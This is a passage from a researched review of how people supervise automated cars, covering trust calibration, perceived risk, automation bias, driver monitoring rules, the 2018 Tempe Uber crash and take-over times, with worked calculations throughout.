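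Carsten and Martens argue that designers should let drivers act by reflex or simple rules where possible, because reasoning from first principles is slow and prone to error. By that standard, a supervising driver should get very little information while the car is moving, and only what helps with actions they may have to take in the next few seconds. Details about routes and speed settings can wait until the car is parked. Robotaxi passengers can take in longer spoken messages because they don't have to watch the road. Staff in remote control rooms must divide their attention among alerts from several vehicles.

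False reassurance is harder to notice than clutter. A screen full of correctly drawn cars suggests that the system detects everything, and a driver may go on believing this because the screen is right nearly every time they check. Warnings can also give false reassurance. Carsten and Martens observe that drivers are likely to assume that the system works well once it is on and that it will warn them if it doesn't, although some of the cars they describe could stop steering and indicate this only by changing an icon. If drivers come to wait for warnings, a display that gives them only some of the time may be worse than one that never does.

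The display may also give the wrong reason. With a weighted formula, software can find the term that decided the matter, as in the example of the van. A neural network has no such terms to read, so engineers may train a second network to explain the first one's decisions. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues did this in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), using driving videos that viewers had annotated with reasons for the car's actions. Such a network can learn to write what an onlooker would find convincing. The researchers tried to prevent this by tying the explanations to the parts of the image the driving network attended to. That makes a false explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the driving network can attend to a pedestrian while braking for the traffic light behind her.

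Wrong explanations do harm even when the driving is good. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed people simulated drives with correct and incorrect explanations. The errors lowered people's opinion of the car's driving ability, although the driving was identical. Those people could tell that something was wrong. A plausible but false explanation may be more dangerous, because it raises trust without giving the driver any reason to check. If a car slows outside a school because the vehicle ahead has slowed, but its screen gives "children nearby" as the reason, the driver may expect it to slow for children the next day, when there is no vehicle ahead.

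Investigators and engineers can test such a message, although a driver cannot. In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) link the need for explanations to crash investigation and mention the NTSB's call for better recording of event data in automated vehicles. If the records include what the car detected, engineers can check the message by rerunning the scene without the children, just as they would to work out a network's priorities.

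## How people judge the risk and how far they trust the vehicle

A driver who understands the car's display still has to judge how dangerous the situation is and how well the car will handle it. Perceived risk is how dangerous a situation feels to a person, which may differ from the measured risk. A driver who feels no danger has little reason to brake, even if the screen clearly shows the car's plan.

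### What makes a ride feel dangerous

Much of the feeling comes from how other vehicles move relative to the car. As the car closes on a vehicle ahead, that vehicle's image grows in the driver's view, which psychologists call looming. If the vehicle ahead has width $W$ and distance $d$, and the gap is closing at speed $\Delta v$, the angle it fills grows at a rate of about

$\dot{\theta} \approx \frac{W\,\Delta v}{d^2}$

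When a car 1.8 m wide is 20 m ahead and the closing speed is 5 m/s, the visual angle it fills grows by 1.3 degrees per second. At 10 m and the same closing speed, the angle grows by 5.2 degrees per second, so halving the gap makes the looming four times as fast.

Another cue is how hard the car would have to brake. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, the steady braking needed to avoid it is $\Delta v^2/2d$, where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed and $d$ is the gap. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, that is a gentle 2 m/s² from 25 m away and a hard 5 m/s² from 10 m.

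Researchers combine such cues into models. *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour* (Xiaolin He, 2024) proposes a model based on "potential collision avoidance difficulty" (PCAD), which scores a situation by the least braking and steering that would avoid a possible collision. The score also accounts for looming, the severity of the collision, errors in the car's own control, and the chance that other drivers do something unexpected. A lorry wandering near the lane line therefore adds to the score even if it would pass safely on its present course. An older model, the driving risk field, defines a zone of risk ahead of the car and adds up how much of it falls on obstacles.

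In a simulator study with 25 participants, Xiaolin He found that experienced drivers and men generally perceived less risk in the same encounters. Trust in the car fell after high-risk encounters.

### Ratings from 2,164 drivers

A much larger study from Delft, He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, used online videos of simulated motorway driving. Participants imagined using the automated car. After each six-second clip, they rated its most dangerous moment from 0 to 10. There were 105 events of four types:

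- the car ahead braked hard
- another car merged in front and then braked hard
- another car changed lanes towards the automated car
- the automated car itself merged into dense traffic

In every type except the lane changes, the researchers varied the cruising speed (80, 100 or 120 km/h), the initial gap (5, 15 or 25 m) and how hard the other car braked (2, 5 or 8 m/s²). The percentages below are each factor's share of the variation in ratings, after setting aside what the other factors explain.

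| Factor | Car ahead brakes | Car merges in front and brakes | Automated car merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial gap | 32% | 17% | 14% |
| Cruising speed | 2.3% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Braking by the other car | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Speed had very little effect on how dangerous the clips seemed, even though, under the assumptions used earlier, a car needs 57 m to stop from 80 km/h and 113 m from 120 km/h. If people are this insensitive to speed in a real car, a supervising driver will object to a short gap long before objecting to a high speed.

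However, the comparison may understate the effect of speed, because the longest gap was five times the shortest while the highest speed was only one and a half times the lowest. All the gaps were also short (even 25 m at 80 km/h is only 1.1 seconds), so the ratings don't show what people think of driving at 120 km/h with plenty of room. A video on a screen gives a weak sense of speed and no sense of braking, and the braking percentages are averages that include clips from before anyone braked.

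A single rating per clip can hide how perceived risk changes during the clip, so He and colleagues inferred a continuous curve for each event. They assumed that perceived risk rises quickly after a scripted moment, such as the start of braking, and fades more slowly. They based the shapes of the rise and fall on data from 25 people who had squeezed a pressure sensor during simulated drives. Software then adjusted the height of each rise until the curve's peak in each clip roughly matched the rating. On nine simulator events held out for testing, the inferred curves differed from those recorded with the pressure sensor by about 0.3 points on the 10-point scale.

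Two clips had almost the same inferred peaks, 5.4 and 5.1, but their averages were 5.4 and 2.8. The first showed steady close following, and the second showed a single episode of braking. A planner that penalised only the worst moment would treat them almost equally, though half an hour of close following is probably much more unpleasant than one sharp brake.

The team then trained a neural network to predict the curves from the vehicles' speeds, distances and accelerations. On events left out of its training, its average error was 0.51 points, compared with 1.62 for PCAD and 2.12 for the driving risk field, and its average correlation with the inferred curve was 0.81. The network relied more on closing speed and the need to brake while perceived risk was rising, and more on the gap and the car's speed while perceived risk was falling. A car that brakes in time but stays close may therefore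 still feel dangerous to people.

The network's error would be larger if it were predicting one person's feelings, because the researchers analysed the data at group level and had the network predict a curve whose smooth shape they had built in. Participants gave up to 84 ratings each, or about 182,000 in total, and the team kept 141,628. It dropped sequences that did not follow the group's pattern within an event, which removes inattentive people but also makes participants look more alike than they are.

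### A smooth fast ride and a safe hard brake

The models' predictions depend mostly on vehicles that people can see. Suppose a car drives at a steady 50 km/h past a row of parked vans on an empty street. Nothing is approaching and the car doesn't need to brake, so a passenger may feel safe. If a child steps out 15 m ahead and the car takes 1 second to react, it hits her at 48 km/h. At 30 km/h it would have stopped with 1.7 m to spare. Until the child appears, a passenger looking at a phone could hardly tell the two speeds apart.

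Suppose the car detects a stopped lorry 40 m ahead and nobody is behind the car. If it responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², it stops 19 m short of the lorry, and the passengers are pressed hard against their seat belts. If it brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the stop is much gentler but ends less than 1 m from the lorry. Many passengers would find the hard stop more frightening, even though it leaves a far larger margin.

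Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, write that people may perceive completely safe behaviour as dangerous if it is unusual and the car does not communicate its intention. They offer a way to assess such cases but do not measure how common they are. A driver who intervenes purely on feeling is likely to step in unnecessarily during the hard stop and to leave the car alone as it passes the vans.

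Evidence is mixed on whether poor visibility makes people more wary, as a blocked view ought to. In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2019) had 19 students rate their trust during simulated drives. Average trust was 3.1 out of 5 in rain that cut visibility to 240 m and 3.5 in sunshine, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' pupils were wider in the rain, which may indicate stress, but pupils also widen in darker scenes. Rain is easier to notice than a view blocked by parked vans, which is ordinary in city driving, so these results may not apply to blocked views.

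### Trust and capability

The standard account of trust in machines comes from Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a review published in 2004. They define trust as an attitude: a person expects the automation to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Besides overtrust and undertrust, Lee and See distinguish three ways in which trust can fail to match a system's capability:

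- Resolution can be poor, meaning that trust hardly changes when capability changes a lot. A driver might give a car 6 out of 7 on the motorway and 5.5 in roadworks where it often fails.
- Trust can lack functional specificity, meaning that it covers the whole car instead of each function. A driver might trust the car to read speed limits because it keeps its lane well.
- Trust can lack temporal specificity, meaning that it follows long-run performance and not the present moment. A driver might trust the car as much in low sun as under cloud.

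Resolution, or how precisely people's trust reflects differences in reliability, is a particular problem for good systems. The review *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* reports that users are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones. A car that is 99.9% reliable fails ten times as often as one that is 99.99% reliable, although the two figures differ by only 0.09 percentage points.

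Some newer cars can hold a conversation, which may make functional specificity (judging trust in each of a car's abilities separately) harder. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) warns that a successful conversation after a driving failure could restore a person's acceptance before the driving has improved. How far trust in one ability carries over to another is still unknown.

### Average trust and correct reliance

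A person's average trust can match a car's average performance even when most of their decisions are wrong. Suppose a commute has 100 situations where the driver could step in. The car handles all 90 on open road but only 5 of the 10 at roadworks, so it succeeds in 95% of them. As in the earlier example, a missed intervention is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary one. The table gives averages for four drivers who follow different rules.

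| When the driver steps in | Situations left to the car | Missed interventions | Unnecessary interventions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 5 | 0 | 495 |
| 5 times, at random | 95% | 4.75 | 4.75 | 475 |
| At 5 of the 10 roadworks, at random | 95% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 250 |
| At all 10 roadworks | 90% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The two drivers who step in five times leave 95% of situations to a car that can handle 95%, so their average reliance looks perfect. The driver who steps in at every roadworks appears to trust the car too little, yet has by far the smallest losses. This works even though the driver cannot tell which roadworks the car will fail to handle.

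*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) draws the same conclusion for AI systems that explain themselves. Designers should help people recognise when a system is reliable and adapt to it, and a change in average trust does not guarantee that people can do this. Many experiments cannot check whether they can. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers treat calibration and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow a system's advice. That count would be the same for both drivers in the middle rows.

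### The 42-person experiment

*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) tested how earlier experience affects trust when a car's performance changes. Forty-two university students watched videos of a simulated Level 3 car. Half began each session with ten videos in which the car succeeded, to produce overtrust, and the others began with ten in which it failed, to produce undertrust.

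Everyone then watched 20 more videos. Over three sessions, the car failed in 1, 4 or 6 of these, which the researchers describe as accuracies of 95%, 80% and 70%. Each video paused before the critical moment, and participants said whether they wanted to take over. After seeing what the car did, they could change their answer, then rated their trust on a 7-point scale.

Stated trust adjusted quickly. After ten failures it averaged between 1.6 and 1.8, and after one more video it rose to between 3.3 and 3.9. After ten successes it started at about 5.3 to 5.5, then fell to around 4.4 at the two lower accuracies. Over the 20 videos, trust was highest at 95% accuracy and lowest at 70%, and the opening videos did not significantly affect the overall score.

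Decisions followed a different pattern. They showed no significant effect of accuracy, but people who had begun with successes more often made a choice that matched what the car went on to do. People who had begun with failures changed their answers more often. (The paper's abstract has this the wrong way round.)

Ayoub and colleagues treat a match as a sign of reliance on the car, but their formula also counts a match when a participant asks to take over before a failure. The overtrusting group therefore made more correct choices, with both kinds of mistake counted equally. This result is not very surprising when the car succeeds in most videos, because leaving it alone is usually right. The score does not show how many failures each group missed, which matters far more on a road.

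People also had fairly good reason to hold on to their early experience. Nobody had told them the car had changed, and someone who saw ten failures and then a 95% accurate car had seen 11 failures in 30 videos, compared with 6 failures in 30 for someone who saw ten successes and then a 70% accurate car. The failures happened only in bad weather, which may have helped participants predict them. Answering a question during a paused video is also much easier than taking the wheel.

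A later experiment found that behaviour can adjust faster than stated trust. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a Level 3 simulator for three motorway drives of about 15 minutes each and let them watch YouTube on the way. One drive combined heavy rain, slight swerves and the threat of losing half their pay. On this drive, people trusted the car less, watched the road more and took over more often than on a sunny one. These reactions are sensible, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of rain, swerving and money.

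In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell immediately, then gradually recovered in full. Drivers monitored the car more as soon as the swerving began and less as soon as it stopped. The results may differ from those of the videos because looking up from a tablet is quick and easy, and a large swerve is unmistakable. The full recovery of trust is worrying because a car that leaves its lane twice in a quarter of an hour has a serious fault, and nobody had told the drivers that it was fixed.

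### Trust ratings as a guide to behaviour

Findings like these support the objection that trust ratings predict reliance poorly. Ebinger and colleagues note that several driving studies found a correlation between trust and monitoring, while others found none. General attitudes can even predict the opposite of what people do. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53% of the automation's failures, compared with 19% for low scorers. In Wright's convoy experiments, the display that people trusted most was not the one that helped them catch the most bad advice.

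Lee and See argue that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so trust guides reliance without fully determining it. Reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence, time and effort. A tired driver may leave the system on without trusting it much, and a driver who trusts it completely may switch it off because she enjoys driving. A weak correlation between trust and reliance therefore does not show that trust is irrelevant.

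That is a good defence of the theory, but the ratings still don't work as a safety test. If many things besides trust determine whether people step in, designers have to observe whether people actually step in. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* treats later delegation, monitoring and responses to limitations as stronger evidence than favourable ratings. Ratings can still help explain why someone failed to intervene, especially if researchers ask about the specific situation. A driver who missed a hazard because she trusted the car needs different help from one who was too busy to notice it.

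### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and to discount contrary information, even when that information is correct. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, like the people who accepted RoboLeader's bad detours. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system gave no alert. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene after its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground.

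A supervised car can lead its driver to make both errors at once. If the screen shows 50 km/h on a 30 km/h street, the driver may accept it even though she has just passed the sign, which is an error of commission. She may also stop looking for pedestrians if the screen shows an empty road, and that can lead to an error of omission.

People do not always know that they are prone to automation bias. In an aviation experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power. Automation bias overlaps with automation complacency, monitoring a system too little because it seems reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that people detected more failures when a system's reliability varied than when it stayed constant. This problem gets harder as cars improve, because carmakers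 cannot sensibly make a car less consistent to keep drivers alert.

### What a year without failure teaches

Trust tends to grow during uneventful driving. In the study by Sheng and colleagues, 275 of the three-minute trials contained at least 30 seconds of automated driving without an event. Participants raised their trust rating during such a stretch in 86 of these trials and lowered it in 51.

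A long run of good trips is some evidence that a car is safe, but it is weak evidence about rare errors. If a car makes a serious error on a fraction $p$ of trips, and trips are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trips is

$(1-p)^n$

If a commuter makes 500 trips a year and her car makes one serious error in 10,000 trips, she has a 95% chance of a year without a serious error. If the car makes one in 1,000, the chance is still 61%. If she starts out thinking the two rates are equally likely, then after a year without a serious error she should be only 61% confident that she has the safer car, since 0.95/(0.95 + 0.61) ≈ 0.61.

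After $n$ trips without an error, a person can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about $3/n$. For 500 trips, that limit is one in 167. To establish a rate below one in 10,000, the commuter would need 30,000 trips without an error, which would take her 60 years. Even that record would be of little use if she had made every trip in good weather and the car fails in fog.

Drivers find it hard to weigh speed against risk from experience because they see the time saved every day but rarely see a serious error. A faster profile that saves 2 minutes per trip saves nearly 17 hours over a year of 500 trips. If it also raises the risk of a serious error from one in 10,000 trips to one in 5,000, the chance of a year without one falls only from 95% to 90%, so most drivers would conclude that the faster profile has no downside.

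A manufacturer can distinguish between error rates that a single driver cannot, because it can combine data from many cars. Two thousand cars making 500 trips each would make a million trips a year. The manufacturer would expect about 100 errors if the rate were one in 10,000 trips, and about 1,000 if it were one in 1,000. A driver who relies only on her own experience ignores nearly all the useful evidence, but she can use the rest only if the company counts errors properly and publishes them.

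### Ways to improve calibration

Training, feedback, adaptive cues and statements of a system's limits can change how people trust it, but the evidence that they improve behaviour varies. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* notes that researchers measure trust calibration in very different ways, which often makes their results hard to compare.

Training has had mixed results. In one study, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, while aviation training reduced omissions among student pilots. A supervising driver mainly has to notice problems the car has missed, so she needs training that reduces omissions. Telling her about automation bias may not be enough, and she probably also needs practice at finding hazards the display leaves out.

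An honest statement of limits has fewer drawbacks and can cover errors that the driver has never seen. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) summarises a 2003 experiment as showing that information about a system's limits and errors helps people avoid both too much and too little reliance. But in the experiment itself, by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who knew why a decision aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve that trust. Similarly, Beggiato and colleagues found that trust in adaptive cruise control rose after drivers read a description of its abilities and limits. An explanation can evidently reassure people without teaching them when to step in.

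A warning is more useful if it names a situation and an action. "The system may misread speed limits" is true of almost any car and gives the driver no action to take. After the Belgian road test, Tesla could tell drivers in Brussels to check the limit whenever they enter a 30 km/h zone, because the car may apply a limit of 50. A short road trial could measure whether such a warning changes behaviour by counting how often drivers correct the speed.

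Feedback after an error gets people's attention, but the effect can be too large or too brief. *Asymmetric Trust Effects* cites a 2015 finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people may rely less on an algorithm after seeing it err. That helps if they were relying on it too much, but otherwise leads to unnecessary interventions. In Ebinger's simulator, by contrast, drivers watched more closely only while the car was swerving. Useful feedback would therefore explain what caused the error and when it could happen again. If the car misses a sign, for example, the driver needs to know whether the fault was in one map entry or affects every zone of that type.

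Adaptive cues have the most direct evidence of improving decisions, though not from cars. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), Okamura and Yamada had 116 people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. Participants chose whether to inspect by hand or use the drone's automatic inspection, which became less reliable in some weather. When someone kept relying on the automation while it was performing badly, the software gave them a simple cue to reconsider. The cues significantly improved people's choices when they were trusting the drone too much.

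The method works without a trust rating because the software responds to what a person does. Similarly, if spray shortened a car's detection range and the driver left the speed at 120 km/h, the car could prompt her to slow down. It would give no prompt if she had already done so. But like an uncertainty display, the cue works only for problems the car can detect. The drone's operators also had time to choose between two ways of working, whereas a driver may have a second to brake. An adaptive cue is therefore better suited to correcting a speed setting before a hazard appears than to prompting an emergency stop.

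## How drivers monitor the vehicle and override it

To stop an automated car from making a mistake, a driver has to watch the road, notice that something is wrong, judge whether the car will handle it, act, and regain control. On the cycle streets in Brussels, where a Tesla repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, the supervising driver had to see the car start to pull out, decide that it was not just giving the cyclist more room, and stop it while there was still space. That driver was on a road test and expected mistakes, whereas a commuter on the same street may not have seen the car make one for months.

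### Watching for something that rarely happens

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem with having people monitor automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then ask people to watch the machine and do the parts that could not be automated. But Bainbridge cited vigilance research suggesting that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on something that hardly changes for more than about half an hour. An alarm can help, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails.

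Bainbridge wrote that people lose skills without practice. A driver who has let the car brake for a year will get control back mainly in situations the software can't handle, which demand more skill than ordinary driving.

People can also easily miss rare targets they are looking for. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A child running into the road is easier to spot than a spanner in a still picture, so these rates do not apply directly to driving. But serious mistakes by a good automated car are much rarer than one in a hundred, so the effect could still be large.

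A better car can therefore be more dangerous to supervise. Suppose one model makes 1,000 serious mistakes in a million trips and its drivers catch 90% of them, which leaves 100. An improved model makes only 300, but its drivers have relaxed and catch 60%, which leaves 120. The improved model would have to make fewer than 100 mistakes to be safer than the old one with no supervision at all. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real catch rates.)

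### Feeling responsible

Drivers may also stop feeling responsible for what the car does. In a proposition published with his dissertation, Suryana argues that they will keep feeling responsible only if they "continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous". He bases this on two chapters about how users of partially automated cars experience safety, trust, responsibility and readiness to intervene. A third chapter describes a driving-simulator experiment that tested different control modes and compared drivers' recorded behaviour with their own sense of control. Behaviour alone could not establish who was responsible, so researchers still have to ask drivers whether they feel responsible.

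Drivers' accounts can connect a sense of danger with a sense of responsibility, but they cannot support the phrase "the only way" because they cannot rule out that training or the threat of a fine would work as well. Dutch doctoral candidates write propositions for debate, so the wording may be deliberately bold.

Carmakers sell automation as a way to make driving less stressful, which is a problem if Suryana is even partly right. In the motorway clips from He and colleagues, speed also hardly affected how dangerous the driving seemed, so a driver in a quiet car at 120 km/h may feel little danger and little responsibility.

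### What driver monitoring can detect

Carmakers monitor drivers to slow their loss of attention. A sensor in the steering wheel can detect hands on the wheel, and a camera facing the driver can track the eyes, eyelids and head. Together they can detect when a driver has let go, fallen asleep or looked away for a long time.

When a Level 3 lane-keeping system is driving, United Nations rules require the car to ask the driver to take over if they leave the seat for more than a second or unbuckle their belt. The car must also keep checking that the driver is available. If it has not detected at least two signs of this in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, it gives a warning. If the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, the car must issue a take-over request. It may start a minimal risk manoeuvre 10 seconds after that request.

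A driver who dozes off just after a successful check could therefore sleep for 55 seconds before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel 2 km in that time. This delay is tolerable at Level 3 because the car is doing the driving, but it would be far too long at Level 2.

Monitoring systems cannot detect whether drivers understand what they are looking at. Under the UN rules, drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or have their head turned mainly towards the driving task. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues showed that this is not always enough. Drivers on a test track supervised a very reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a large bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands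 on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to respond. Explaining the system's limits beforehand did not prevent these crashes.

A more advanced monitor could warn a driver who has not looked at a hazard the car has detected. But like an uncertainty display, it would not help with a hazard the car had missed.

Drivers also cannot count on a warning when the self-driving feature is working poorly. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) reports that NHTSA has upgraded an investigation covering 3.2 million Teslas. The investigation began after crashes in which the feature failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility.

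### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with one test driver on board, according to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for a second at this point, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently for no reason. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever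 its software was driving. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and hit her at 39 mph.

The test driver had been looking down at her phone and looked up about a second before impact. To stop in time from 45 mph, with a 1-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s², she would have needed to see the danger about 2.4 seconds before the car reached the woman. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

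The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber automated test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, but it also criticised Uber's oversight. The company had cut the crew in each vehicle from two people to one and rarely reviewed the video it recorded of its test drivers. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

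To reduce unnecessary braking, Uber had restricted its software's ability to brake and relied on the driver to make up for it, without checking whether she was watching. If the software had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the emergency, the car would have hit the pedestrian at less than 20 mph. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them.

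### When stepping in is worthwhile

A driver who has noticed a hazard still has to decide whether to leave it to the car. By the rule from the section on displays, stepping in is worthwhile when the chance $p$ that the car is about to make a mistake is high enough:

$p > \frac{C_u}{C_u + C_m}$

Here $C_u$ is the cost of an unnecessary intervention and $C_m$ the cost of a missed one. If the costs are 1 and 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. A driver who steps in exactly at this threshold will make 100 unnecessary interventions for every necessary one. This is the right policy if the costs are accurate, though it would look like undertrust to a passenger.

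Drivers cannot apply the rule exactly because they cannot tell a 0.5% chance of failure from a 2% chance by looking through the windscreen, and they have seen too few failures to learn the difference.

The harm from a wrong decision also depends on the situation. Braking gently on an empty road does almost no harm, but with a lorry close behind, an unnecessary hard stop might have a harm score of 25 instead of 1, which would raise the threshold for intervening to 20%. Failing to intervene when needed does more harm at higher speeds, so the threshold falls just as the driver has less time to think.

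The rule also assumes that stepping in always works. If it works only with probability $s$, the condition becomes

$p > \frac{C_u}{C_u + sC_m}$

If a crash is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary override, and an override has a 10% chance of preventing the crash, overriding is worthwhile when the probability of a crash without it is above about 9%. Waiting half a second to see whether the car brakes helps the driver estimate that probability, but makes an override less likely to succeed.

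A driver can do better by taking small precautions early. Moving a foot over the brake has no downside, so it is worth doing on the slightest suspicion, and it leaves more time to decide whether to brake. Slowing down before a school or a blind bend adds little time to the trip. A driver can also follow a rough rule, such as "brake if the car hasn't started slowing by the point where I would", without estimating any probabilities.

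### Deciding in half a second

*Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people trade speed against risk when a car offers a suggestion that may be wrong. Its three tasks were avoiding another vehicle at a junction, overtaking a slow vehicle, and choosing between a shorter and a longer route.

First, 315 people in China rated each possible outcome from −10 to 10, assuming that the car's suggestion was correct. Their average ratings for the junction were:

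| | Car suggests avoiding | Car suggests not avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Person avoids | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Person does not avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

These ratings imply a threshold, although the researchers do not calculate one. Failing to avoid a real danger lowers the rating by 5.57 + 3.96 = 9.53 points, and avoiding an imaginary one lowers it by 2.77 − 0.25 = 2.52. The threshold is 2.52/(2.52 + 9.53), or 21%, which is much higher than 1%. A 21-point scale may be too coarse to show that a serious crash is a hundred times worse than a short delay.

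The ratings for overtaking are stranger, because people put the loss from holding back when the car rightly suggests passing at 6.66 points, and the loss from passing when it rightly suggests holding back at only 3.17. Taken literally, these ratings mean people thought missing a safe pass was about twice as bad as making a dangerous one. They may have been rating how it feels to ignore the car's advice more than the consequences of ignoring it.

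In each of the next two experiments, 54 people watched simulated drives on a monitor. The car announced how accurate it was and made a suggestion, and participants pressed a key to choose. The researchers weighted the questionnaire ratings by the car's accuracy and calculated how far people's choices fell short of the best possible score.

| Time allowed | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| No limit | 15% |
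| 2.5 seconds | 24% |
| 1.5 seconds | 38% |
| 0.5 seconds | 49% |

With no time limit, people took 3.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 seconds. That row covers cars with accuracies of 60%, 90% and 99%, while the other rows cover only 90%, so they are only roughly comparable. Under time pressure, participants followed the car's suggestion more often in the junction task and chose the cautious option more often in the other two. One participant said they had no time to think and just pressed what the car had suggested.

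The "best possible" score depends on the questionnaire, and some of the choices that lowered people's scores would be sensible on a real road. Suppose a car that is 90% accurate suggests not avoiding a possible danger. Following the suggestion scores 0.9 × 2.77 − 0.1 × 3.96 = 2.1, while avoiding scores 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57 = 0.8, so avoiding counts as the worse choice in the study. But if a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the driver should avoid whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%, and here it is 10%.

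The finding that quality fell under time pressure is more convincing than the exact percentages, because the researchers used the same scoring for all three time limits. The drop may well be larger on the road, where a driver also has to steer and brake and usually gets no suggestion to react to.

Zhang and colleagues also tested having the car beep before the suggestion only when they expected people to choose badly. The eight participants reached 79% of the best score with these selective beeps, compared with 41% when the car beeped every time and 29% with no beeps. However, their share of correct choices was only slightly higher with selective beeps than with beeps every time, and eight people are too few for a firm conclusion.

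### How speed shrinks the time to act

Suppose a driver can first see a hazard at a distance $s$. If the car travels at speed $v$ and can brake at $a$, the driver has to start braking within

$t = \frac{s}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$

Higher speed shortens this time because the car reaches the hazard sooner and needs more distance to stop. The table is for a hazard that comes into view 60 m ahead and a car that brakes at 7 m/s².

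| Speed | Time to notice, judge and start braking |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6.6 s |
| 50 km/h | 3.3 s |
| 60 km/h | 2.4 s |
| 80 km/h | 1.1 s |
| 100 km/h | 0.2 s |

At 50 km/h, a driver has about as much time as Zhang's participants took when nobody hurried them. At 60 km/h, the driver has roughly the time at which the average shortfall was 24%. Going from 50 to 100 km/h removes nearly all of the driver's time.

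A supervising driver may have less time than this, because they first have to find out whether the car will brake. If the car normally brakes for a queue at a rate $b$, the driver cannot know that it has failed until it passes the point where it should have started. The time from there to the last chance for a hard stop is

$t = v\left(\frac{1}{2b} - \frac{1}{2a}\right)$

At 50 km/h, if a car normally brakes at a gentle 2 m/s², its driver has 2.5 seconds to notice that the car has not started braking. At 3 m/s² the driver has 1.3 seconds, and at 5 m/s² only 0.4. Braking later thus makes the car harder to supervise, even if its top speed stays the same.

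This second formula gives the driver more time at higher speeds when a queue is visible from far away, since the car should start braking earlier. That is little help when a bend or a parked van hides the hazard, because the driver's time then depends on how far they can see.

### Ten seconds' notice at Level 3

A Level 3 driver may be reading when the car signals them to take over, so they need time to look up, work out what is going on and take the wheel. This time varies widely. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, combined 129 studies and found a mean take-over time of 2.7 seconds. The averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Individual drivers' times can vary more than these averages do.

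*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports how long 26 people in a simulator took to resume control when there was no emergency. The median was 4.6 seconds for drivers with no other task and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. People hurry when they see danger, but a carmaker that allowed only the median time would give half of them too little.

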